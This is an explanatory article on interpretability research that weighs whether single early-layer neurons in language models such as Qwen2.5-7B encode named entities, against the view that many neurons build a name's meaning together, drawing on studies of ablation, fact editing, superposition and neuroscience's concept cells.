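# Do single neurons in the early layers of language models encode named entities?

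## Tokens, names and neurons inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "Barack Obama was born in", a capable model will most likely continue with "Hawaii". Its parameters therefore store some information about Obama, and at some point in the computation the model must use his name to retrieve it. When the model processes the name "Barack Obama", does a single neuron represent him?

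An entity is the particular person, place, organisation or work that a name refers to, and a mention is the text that names it. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) argue that many entities have a single neuron that encodes them, usually in the first few layers, which they call an entity cell. Other researchers think that many neurons in the early layers together build the meaning of a name from its pieces, a process known as detokenization.

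### From text to vectors

Most of the evidence for entity cells comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Its model card lists 7.61 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the largest open model in the series. Anyone can download these parameters, so researchers can read and overwrite any intermediate value the model computes.

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word that the model reads as a single symbol. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens, built with byte-level byte-pair encoding. That procedure starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often, so frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. A famous surname is probably a single token, while a misspelling of it is split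 into several, so the model can receive two spellings of the same name as quite different sequences.

Each token then becomes a vector, which in Qwen2.5-7B is a list of 3,584 numbers. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream at that token's position. The model has 28 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (also called a feed-forward block), and both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the stream as a running sum. For layer *i*:

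$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \text{attention}_i + \text{MLP}_i$$

Here $r_0$ is the vector of the bare token. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one component added and subtract it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Only attention moves information between positions. At each token, the attention block adds a weighted mixture of information from that token and earlier ones to the stream. A mask blocks information from later tokens. The MLP block processes each position separately, so it can use information from other tokens only if attention has already moved it to that position.

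### How a name comes together at its last token

The causal mask limits what the model can compute at each word of a name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Seattle's Space Needle. The model cannot add facts about Seattle to the vector at "Space", because the text might be about "Space Jam" or a "Space Station". Both words are available only at "Needle". "Barack" alone narrows the possibilities much more than "Space" does. But "Barack Obama" and "Michelle Obama" end in the same word, and the vector at "Obama" can distinguish the two people only after attention has copied information from the first name. For a neuron in the third layer, this copying must happen in the three attention blocks that come before it.

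Lad and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that a larger share of attention falls on the five preceding positions in the early layers than in the later ones. This is what one would expect if the early layers join up the parts of words and names.

*Patchscopes* (2024) follows one name through the layers. The researchers ran an open model, Vicuna 13B, on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and copied the vector at the last token after a given layer. They then substituted it for a placeholder in a second prompt, which led the model to describe whatever was in that position. With the vector from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom (Wales). At layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It did not describe Diana herself, with her dates, until layer 6.

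The same researchers repeated this for 400 entities, half of them popular and half obscure, and compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's. The match improved over roughly the first five layers and then slowly declined, though the decline may be an artefact of the placeholder. Obscure entities scored much lower throughout. These results show when a name becomes usable, but not how many neurons are involved.

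More direct evidence that the last token matters comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues corrupted the name in a prompt, then restored the model's original vector at a single position and layer to see which restorations recovered the right answer. On average, restoring the last token of the name had a decisive effect. In the early layers, that effect vanished when they kept the MLP blocks frozen in their corrupted state, which suggests that it depends largely on those blocks. In some prompts, however, an earlier token of the name carried the effect, and in one case no token of the name stood out.

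Early attention may also play a larger role in Qwen models than in some other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports similar tests on several model families. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B the effect was mainly in the early MLP blocks, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B it was mainly in early attention, even for single-token subjects. This result may not carry over to the larger, related model behind most of the entity-cell evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that only MLP neurons are involved.

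In later layers, the vector at the name's last token comes to encode information associated with the name. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) translated such vectors into vocabulary tokens. At layer 40 of a GPT-2 model, the top-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". The dispute over entity cells concerns an earlier step, in which the model first identifies whom or what the name refers to.

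### What a neuron is

An MLP neuron is one channel of an MLP block. It has a detector, which responds to a pattern in the residual stream, and a written vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its response. The size of the response is the neuron's activation. If $x$ is the (normalised) vector that enters the block, $a_j(x)$ the activation of neuron $j$ and $w^{\text{out}}_j$ its written vector, the whole block computes

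$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w^{\text{out}}_j$$

In the simplest design, the detector is a single vector $w^{\text{in}}_j$. The dot product $w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot x$ measures how strongly $x$ points in the detector's direction. The activation equals this dot product, or zero if the dot product is negative, so the neuron either adds its written vector or adds nothing.

Qwen and Llama use a gated design instead, in which every neuron has two reading vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as

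$$a_j(x) = \text{Swish}(w^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot x)\,\times\,(w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore controls how much of the other factor passes through, and that factor supplies a size and a sign. If the gate's dot product is 3, a second dot product of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and one of −2 gives about −5.7. If the gate's dot product is −3, the activation is only about 0.3 in size in either case. The same neuron can therefore add its written vector in one context and subtract it in another, so strongly negative activations count as responses just as strongly positive ones do.

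Yona and colleagues simplify a neuron to one detecting vector and one written vector, leaving out the gate. This doesn't affect their measurements, because they record the activation after the gate has acted, just before it multiplies the written vector.

The direction a neuron reads is often related to the direction it writes. Gerstner and Schütze compared the two in 12 models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and found that early and middle layers contain many neurons that write roughly what they detect. They think these neurons help enrich the representation of a concept once it has appeared. An entity cell would fit that description, but so would a neuron for something much broader, such as politicians.

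*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 layers with 18,944 neurons each for the 7B model. Qwen2.5 kept that architecture, and *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, gives the same figures for Qwen2.5-7B. The model therefore has 28 × 18,944 = 530,432 neurons. For Obama, Yona and colleagues identify neuron 10,941 in layer 2, which they label L2-N10941 (layers are numbered from 0 to 27). With half a million neurons, one will rank first for any name, so ranking first is weak evidence without a further test to support it.

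### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Feucht and colleagues cite examples from the Pythia models that activate on phrases as different as "apple developer" and "research.gate". A neuron that responds to Obama may therefore also respond to things unrelated to him.

The usual explanation is superposition. A feature is any property that the model represents, such as "is a capital city". A model has more features than neurons, so each feature is represented by a pattern over several neurons, and each neuron is part of several patterns. This works as long as few features are present at the same time. Superposition does not rule out entity cells. Gerstner and Schütze mention a middle position in the earlier literature, on which each feature corresponds to a small combination of neurons, which may consist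 of just one neuron.

Researchers who take superposition seriously often replace neurons with learned features. They find these features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to approximate an MLP block's output from its input. Each direction is a learned feature that ideally has one meaning. But the reconstruction is never exact, and learned features can also be polysemantic. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on plain neurons too early.

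### Correlation, intervention and ablation

Suppose a neuron is highly active in every prompt about Obama. This correlation has several possible explanations. The neuron might respond to American presidents in general, or to the token "Obama" regardless of which person it refers to. It might also respond only to Obama himself, while later layers don't use its output. An intervention helps test this last possibility. The researcher changes the neuron's activation, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and observes how the output changes. If answers about Obama get worse and answers about other people do not, the neuron plays some causal role in producing the answers about Obama.

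The most common intervention is ablation, which overrides a neuron's normal activation. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a collection of texts, because a neuron's usual activation may not be zero. Negative ablation, which Yona and colleagues use, multiplies the activation by a negative number $\alpha$, which reverses the sign of the neuron's contribution.

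Negative ablation is a much stronger treatment than the other two. A neuron with activation $a$ contributes $a\,w^{\text{out}}$ to the stream, and scaling its activation by $\alpha$ changes the stream by $(\alpha - 1)\,a\,w^{\text{out}}$. Zero ablation therefore subtracts the neuron's contribution once. Setting $\alpha = -3$, the most extreme value Yona and colleagues use, subtracts it four times. The later layers then receive a sizeable signal pointing away from whatever the neuron represents, and performance could drop because of that signal as well as the missing information.

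Even the milder kinds of ablation have this problem to some degree. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, separate two sources of damage: the loss of what the neuron computed, and the noise from pushing the model into a state it does not normally enter. They replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in the model Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to about 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation, but to between 18% and 27% when they used activations from unrelated inputs. The experiment ablated attention neurons in bulk, so it doesn't measure the effect of ablating a single MLP neuron, but it does show that the replacement value can matter as much as the removal.

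### PopQA

Testing whether a model has lost its knowledge of an entity requires questions about that entity with known answers. Yona and colleagues take theirs from PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions that Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Mallen, Asai and colleagues built the questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They chose 16 relations, including place of birth, occupation, author, capital and religion, wrote a question template for each, such as "In what city was [subject] born?", and filled in the subjects. Every subject also has a popularity figure, taken from the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

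For almost every relation, the models that Mallen and colleagues tested answered far more accurately about popular subjects, meaning those with many page views. Some relations were also easy because a model can often infer a person's country from the name, or answer "red" to a question about colour, without any stored facts about the subject. A model can therefore still answer correctly after an intervention has removed all access to the entity.

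For their experiments, Yona and colleagues cut the set down to 200 popular entities with at least two questions each, which they called PopQA-200. They started with countries, cities and widely known people, then filled the remaining places by popularity. The list has 82 locations, 48 people and 6 organisations. The other 64 are mostly films and other works, and quite a few of these have everyday words as titles, such as *Up*, *It*, *Saw* and *Friends*.

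## The view that one early neuron can stand for an entity

The strongest form of this view is that a model can recognise a well-known entity with a single neuron. When Qwen2.5-7B reads "Barack Obama", early attention copies information about "Barack" to the last token. Neuron L2-N10941 then becomes strongly active there, and the vector it writes marks that position as being about Obama. Later layers respond by retrieving facts that the neuron itself does not store, such as his birthplace or party.

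Yona and colleagues write that the neurons behave like a "latent entity vocabulary". The phrase suggests an analogy with the tokenizer's vocabulary, in which each token has an entry with its own starting vector. In an entity vocabulary, each entity would have one neuron a few layers later, and the vector that neuron writes would be the entity's entry. A tokenizer can't assign these entries, because several people can share a name and one person can have several names, so the model would have to learn them in training.

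Such a vocabulary can't be very large. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B, where the search finds most of its candidates, have 113,664 MLP neurons, which presumably also serve other purposes. English Wikipedia has millions of articles. Most entities therefore can't have their own neuron, and the claim is only about well-known ones.

Yona and colleagues call entity cells "reproducible but model-dependent". They found clear causal evidence in Qwen2.5-7B, but weaker or less consistent evidence in other model families. They also accept that their search, which ranks neurons one at a time, may miss entities that the model encodes with several neurons together. So they don't rule out other mechanisms alongside the cells.

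Itay Yona, the first author, had already presented the idea in a Hugging Face post with the same title. The post calls it the "subject-as-key" hypothesis, meaning that the model uses the subject of a question as a key to look up everything it knows about that subject. This differs from having one neuron per fact, since a single key would give access to all the facts. An online summary of the post describes the neurons as both storing and accessing all knowledge about an entity. The paper makes a weaker claim, that they "gate access to distributed factual circuits". That is easier to believe, because the single vector a neuron writes would have to hold a great deal of information to contain Obama's whole biography.

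### MLP blocks as key-value memories

The word "key" comes from an older idea about MLP blocks. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each neuron works like a memory entry, with its detector as the key and the vector it writes as the value. In this scheme, an entity cell would be a neuron whose key matches one entity and whose value represents that entity. Mor Geva is also an author of the entity-cell paper.

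To find out what the keys detect, they sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

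This supports the idea that single neurons can have a recognisable meaning. Other results from the same study fit the idea of entity cells less well. The neurons had 3.6 patterns each on average, so most were not devoted to one thing. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, and the passages often shared only their last word. An exact name is also a shallow pattern, so an early neuron that detects the words "Barack Obama" would not be surprising. It would be surprising if the same neuron also responded to a nickname for him or to his name in another script.

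The study also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons. Geva and colleagues compared each active neuron's top word with the whole layer's top word. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron, so the layers were combining many small contributions. But this experiment tested next-word prediction on arbitrary pieces of text, and hundreds of neurons could be active at "Obama" while only one of them encodes his identity.

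Researchers still use the key-value picture. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these neurons are almost as easy to interpret as the features that sparse autoencoders learn. If so, individual neurons are a reasonable place to start looking for entities.

### Lookup by a whole layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the memory idea to facts about named subjects in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, corrupting the name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the experiment on the newer model Gemma-2-2B,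 where the gap between the MLP and attention effects is largest in layers 3 to 10.

Like the entity-cell view, these results point to the MLP blocks at the last token of the name. But Meng and colleagues explicitly depart from the idea that each neuron is a separate memory. In their account, the key for a subject is the whole list of activations in a block, so every neuron contributes to the lookup. An entity cell would be the special case where one neuron's activation is so large, or the vector it writes so important to later layers, that this neuron produces most of the lookup's effect.

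They tested their account by editing the model. To get the key for the Space Needle, they placed the name after 50 short random texts and averaged the activations at its last token. They then changed the output matrix so that this key would retrieve a new value that made the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of test statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, against 22.2% for the unedited model. So the activations at a name's last token are distinctive enough to serve as a key for that subject. But the method works just as well if the key is spread over thousands of neurons, so its success is not evidence for entity cells in particular. It also isn't strong evidence about where the model originally stored the fact. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* cites later work that changed facts by editing weights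 away from the places where tracing had located them.

### Gradual enrichment

*Dissecting Recall* also gives the fullest account of how a model gets from the name to the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied about 1,200 questions in each of GPT-2 and GPT-J. They measured how much the vector at the subject's last token encodes about the subject by counting how many of the vector's 50 top-scoring vocabulary tokens, leaving out common words, also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose steadily through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the bare token vectors in GPT-2.

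Next they set the MLP outputs at that token to zero for ten consecutive early layers, which cut the share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. They describe a process of enrichment, in which successive MLP blocks add attributes of the subject to the vector. The 2025 paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats this result as established.

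The model picks out the answer only after this enrichment. In the enriched vector, the right answer ranks about 1,000th on average among all vocabulary tokens. In 68% of the questions, attention heads in the upper layers then moved it to the top at the end of the prompt. These heads rely on the enriched vector. When Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave them the subject's vectors from an early layer instead, they retrieved the answer up to 50% less often.

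Supporters of the entity-cell view can accept most of this, including that MLP blocks add attributes over many layers and that attention selects the one needed to answer the question. They disagree about how enrichment starts. If enrichment is gradual throughout, the subject's identity also builds up gradually, from many neurons in several blocks, and no single neuron is essential. On the entity-cell view, one neuron determines the identity in one step, and the later blocks enrich the vector because that neuron was active.

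The 88% result fits both accounts, because switching off ten MLP blocks removes any entity cell in them, along with everything the cell would have triggered. The attribute measurements don't settle the question either. Geva, Bastings and colleagues warn that translating vectors into vocabulary tokens is only approximate, especially in early layers. Later layers might be able to identify Obama from a vector written in layer 2 even if it doesn't resemble the words "president" or "Hawaii". To test the two accounts, a researcher has to change a single neuron and leave the rest of its block alone. This should make little difference if identity is spread over many neurons.

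### Grandmother cells and concept cells

Yona and colleagues take their title from a long argument in neuroscience. In a 1969 lecture at MIT, Jerome Lettvin told a mocking story about a surgeon who frees a patient from memories of his mother by removing the brain cells that code for her, and then moves on to "grandmother cells". In Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), the surgeon removes a single cell. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, he removes several thousand, one by one. The strict hypothesis that people now argue about matches Quanta's version, with one neuron per person. The idea is older than Lettvin's story, and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, connects it to similar proposals by William James, Jerzy Konorski and Horace Barlow.

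Whether a single neuron can stand for an entity became a serious question when Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried, Christof Koch and others recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One neuron fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and not for other actors. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, another neuron fired for both pictures of Halle Berry and her written name, and in later recordings some cells responded to a name spoken by a computer voice. Quian Quiroga calls such neurons concept cells because they respond to a person or thing however the patient encounters it.

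Quian Quiroga does not think the Aniston neurons are grandmother cells. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, describe the code as sparse: only a small fraction of neurons respond to any one thing. Quian Quiroga told Quanta Magazine that if there were only one Aniston neuron, the chance of finding it would be close to zero. Assuming that people distinguish about 20,000 concepts, his team estimated that millions of cells code for each concept and that each cell codes for dozens of often related concepts. Some of the Aniston neurons also fired for her co-stars.

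This argument doesn't carry over to language models. It depends on electrodes reaching only a tiny sample of the brain's 86 billion neurons, which means that finding one cell by luck implies many more. The search for entity cells covers every MLP neuron in the model, so it could find a cell that is the only one of its kind, and finding it would be no evidence of others. Researchers can test directly for backups by silencing the cell.

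Some entities share a neuron, as some concepts do in the brain. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron ranks first for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid. The overlap could come from an association like the one between Aniston and her co-stars, or from the shared word "Madrid".

Concept cells and entity cells also differ in timing. Concept cells fire about 300 milliseconds after the patient sees a picture, which is too late for them to be what recognises it. They seem to be involved in memory and thought after recognition. An entity cell is supposed to act near the start of processing and do the recognising itself. In one experiment, concept cells for the film character Shrek also responded to the pronoun "he" when it referred to Shrek. The entity-cell experiments used aliases, acronyms, misspellings and translations, which are a less demanding test than a pronoun because they are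 all still names.

The psychologists Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that the brain may contain neurons that fire only for one's grandmother, but argue that these have little or no effect on recognising her. They cite recordings from monkeys in which some neurons were tuned to specific categories. When the researchers left those neurons out of the analysis, the remaining ones distinguished the categories just as well. Thomas and French also say they know of no patient who lost only the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object.

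The monkey result comes from leaving neurons out of a calculation, not from removing them from the animals' brains. It shows that the remaining neurons carry enough information, but not that the brain relies on them. The same objection applies to entity cells, but an experiment can answer it, because a researcher can remove the neuron from a language model and ask the question again. If a cell is selective and recall still works without it, Thomas and French's description would fit it well.

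Before the entity-cell paper, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) had already reported person neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Some neurons near the end of CLIP's image network respond to one famous person in photographs, in drawings and in images of the written name. They respond more weakly to related people and things. The neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds to Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues thought these weaker responses made the neurons unlike grandmother neurons as many neuroscientists use the term. CLIP shows that training can produce neurons for individual people without anyone designing them. But these neurons come after most of the image processing, so they make an entity neuron in the second or third layer of a language model only slightly more plausible.

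### What the view predicts

If a single early neuron gives access to what the model knows about Obama, four things should follow:

- The neuron should be selective. It should respond to his name in all sorts of sentences and respond much less to Michelle Obama or to other presidents.
- Silencing it should damage recall of every kind of fact about him, from his birthplace to his occupation, and leave answers about other people alone. Yona and colleagues report this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B.
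- Activating it where the name is missing should bring those facts back. They report that this works for most of the entities they tested.
- The spelling should not matter, as long as the model knows whom the text refers to. The same neuron should respond to an alias, a misspelling or the name in another language.

A neuron could satisfy some of these predictions and fail others. Silencing a detector for the word "Obama" might well stop the model from recalling facts about him, but the detector should not respond to names that don't contain the word. Redundancy makes the second prediction harder to interpret, because a neuron might be sufficient to identify Obama but not necessary, if other neurons also identify him. Activating it would then restore the facts, even though silencing it would change very little.

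## The view that early layers build a name from many neurons

On the rival view, Qwen2.5-7B identifies Barack Obama through many neurons rather than one dedicated to him. Attention copies "Barack" to the last token of the name, and many MLP neurons in the first few layers then respond to the combination of first and last name. Each of these neurons also responds to other things, but only his name activates all of them together. The vectors they write add up to a direction that later layers can detect, even if any one of these neurons is removed.

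One argument for this view is that a model can represent more names with groups of neurons than with single neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with about 5 million neurons, probably has information about more people than that. The neurons in a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B form more than a trillion different groups of three. Groups that share neurons interfere with each other, so the usable number is much smaller, but it can still far exceed the number of neurons. This argument doesn't rule out entity cells for the most famous people.

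### The origin of the term

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) introduced the term "de-tokenization" for the way the early layers of their models seemed to turn arbitrary pieces of text into meaningful units. Their examples, however, were single neurons. One responded to "ing" when it completed the word "Trending", which the tokenizer had split in two. Three others responded to the token "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Elsewhere in these models, they noticed neurons for famous people and geographic regions.

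These were unusual models, because the researchers had designed them to reduce superposition. They replaced the normal activation function with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns the inputs to a layer's neurons into shares that add up to 1, and the layer multiplies each input by its share. If one neuron has an input of 4 and three others have 0, the 4 stays close to 4. If all four have an input of 1, each shrinks to a quarter. A pattern spread over several neurons loses most of its strength, so training favors putting each feature in one neuron.

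In blind ratings, the change raised the share of neurons with an apparent meaning from about 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but much less in the largest model. The increase was especially large in the early layers, where Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with ordinary models. So a single neuron can recognise a multi-token word when the architecture favours this. Their earlier failure suggests that ordinary models usually do it some other way, though perhaps nobody had looked in the right place.

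### Compound words in ordinary models

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for the process in the Pythia family of ordinary models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, simple classifiers that read only a few neurons. If a probe can detect a feature from one neuron, that neuron carries the information, but if the probe needs several, the feature may be in superposition.

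They chose 21 compound words whose parts have different meanings on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, they searched for neurons that respond to the pair but not to either word without the other. They found many neurons that did this almost perfectly, which seemed to be evidence for dedicated neurons.

When tested on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words that begin with "Schönhe". A test that compares a phrase only with close variants of itself can therefore make a polysemantic neuron look dedicated to that phrase.

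Gurnee and colleagues found no single neuron that reliably detected "social security", but by adding up the activations of three neurons from the same layer, they could separate the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. Each neuron also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these phrases were mostly different for each neuron, so only "social security" produced a high total.

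Short phrases suit this kind of code because they exclude one another. A token that completes "social security" cannot also complete "prime factors", so the two phrases can share a neuron without both activating it at once. Most names exclude one another in the same way. The token that ends "Barack Obama" doesn't also end "Angela Merkel", so by this argument names are good candidates for superposition.

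The weights give some indirect support for this view. In theory, a neuron in this kind of code needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that it stays off unless several things match. Gurnee and colleagues found that combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning, such as one for French text. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the model's error on French by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

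These results are the best evidence for the rival view, but they are about phrases, not people. The experiment on compound words also did not silence the neurons, so it shows only what information they carry. For most phrases, one to five neurons identified the phrase notably better than the rest, though many others still did well. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with simplified models of superposition, in which each feature has a main neuron and several minor ones. If a model encoded Obama this way, his main neuron would look much like an entity cell.

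### Neurons that detect exact strings

Other work from the same year found dedicated neurons in early layers. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons are either active or exactly zero, so the researchers could record which inputs activated each neuron.

Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity, and if it was active at least 95% of the time when those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 of these neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Different layers mostly covered different tokens, and together they covered more than 10,000. They got similar results for n-grams of two and three tokens, with more specialised neurons in larger models.

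This favours the entity-cell view, since a two-word name is also a short sequence of tokens. Voita and colleagues also found that in some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never became active in a sample of over 20 million tokens. Some of these neurons may be useless, but they suggest that others could detect patterns too rare to occur in the sample. A neuron for a little-known person would also stay inactive in such a sample, so this finding favours the entity-cell view too.

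The detectors' output fits the idea of an entity cell less well. An entity cell is supposed to add a representation of the thing it detects, but more than 80% of the token detectors write a vector that points away from the tokens that activate them. The neuron for "weather", for example, promotes likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. These neurons seem to remove the current token to make room for a prediction.

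The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a large model can have dedicated neurons for a large share of them. There are vastly more possible pairs of tokens, too many for a model to have a neuron for each useful pair. Voita and colleagues attribute the dedicated neurons to the small number of simple patterns that early layers have to process.

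### A test on athletes' names

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied how a pretrained language model gets from an athlete's name to their sport, using names with two tokens, such as Michael Jordan. They reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6. The input was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and the output was a choice between American football, baseball and basketball. This reduced version was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

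The task can't be done by addition alone. Suppose a neuron's response is just the sum of what the two tokens contribute. The responses to "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" must then add up to the same total as the responses to "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". If the neuron detects the two real basketball players, it must also respond to at least one of the invented ones. The model needs a step that checks for both parts at once, and one neuron can do this:

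$$\text{ReLU}(\text{is Michael} + \text{is Jordan} - 1)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if both parts are present and 0 if only one is.

The first hypothesis they tested was single-step detokenization. It holds that many neurons each perform this kind of check directly on the tokens and write out everything the model stores about the athlete. They set aside the simplest version, with one neuron per athlete, because it would involve no superposition. In their version athletes could share neurons. It made several predictions, and the experiments went against them:

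- The MLP layers should work independently, since each neuron reads the tokens directly. But when the researchers replaced the signal from one MLP layer to another with its average, performance fell significantly, especially for signals from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about one athlete. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan, ablated each neuron in the five layers in turn, and measured the effect on each answer. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only exception was a moderate correlation between the year he joined the NBA and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.
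- The neurons that pass the sport on to later layers should combine the two names themselves. In the median case, only about 23% of the combining took place in the neuron's own activation function. Earlier layers had already done most of it.

The dependence between layers is consistent with entity cells, because a cell in layer 2 is supposed to act through the layers after it. The result for Jordan's nine facts is harder to reconcile with them. An entity cell for Jordan should have a large effect on all nine facts, which would have raised the correlations. The researchers also looked at the individual data points and found no such relationship. But the experiment tested only one athlete in one model and did not cover neurons in layers 0 and 1. It also replaced each activation with its average, which is a milder intervention than negative ablation, and other neurons may have compensated for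 the loss.

The team then considered a hypothesis they called hash and lookup. In computing, hashing turns an input into a code that looks random, so that similar inputs get unrelated codes. The first MLP layers might do this to names, so that "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" no longer resemble each other. Later layers could then look up facts from the codes. One neuron might respond to the codes of all basketball players and another to the codes of everyone who played in Chicago. Different facts about Jordan would then depend on different neurons, as they did in the experiment.

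The pure version of the hashing hypothesis also failed. Pure hashing would treat all names alike, but the MLP blocks wrote larger vectors for known athletes than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames. It would also hide the athlete's sport until the lookup, but a simple classifier could already partly read the sport in the early layers, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Accuracy rose more between layers 4 and 5, which could be a sign of lookup. Hashing also requires the MLP outputs to lose the additive structure of the input, and they were about 60% to 70% of the way there. The researchers concluded that a partial version of the hypothesis may be true, but they admit that it is very hard to disprove and that they mostly failed in their larger aim of working out the mechanism.

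They did find one neuron with a fairly clear role, in layer 5. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. But the neuron stands for playing baseball, an attribute that many people share, and on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

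### When the parts of a word come together

Language models start to combine the tokens of a name before any MLP neuron could identify it. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) showed this for the smallest GPT-2 model without running it on any text. Attention in the first layer depends only on the tokens and their positions, so they could calculate from the weights how strongly each token would attend to every other token in the vocabulary.

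One of the layer's 12 attention heads gave high scores to pairs of tokens that belong together. Out of about 50,000 tokens, it scored "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest for "Jackson". For "iens", the top token was "sap", which completes "sapiens". On average, this head's scores predicted which pairs are common in web text with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other parts of the calculation gave higher scores to nearby tokens. Together, these two effects bring information about the first name to the surname. But the same head does this for both Peter Jackson and Michael Jackson, so a later component has to distinguish the two people.

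Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied the next steps, mainly in Llama2-7B. They first showed that the model distinguishes real words from shuffled pieces of words. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 89% accuracy from the vector at the last token in layer 13. Accuracy was only 61% from the vector at the token before it, so the distinction depends on the word being complete.

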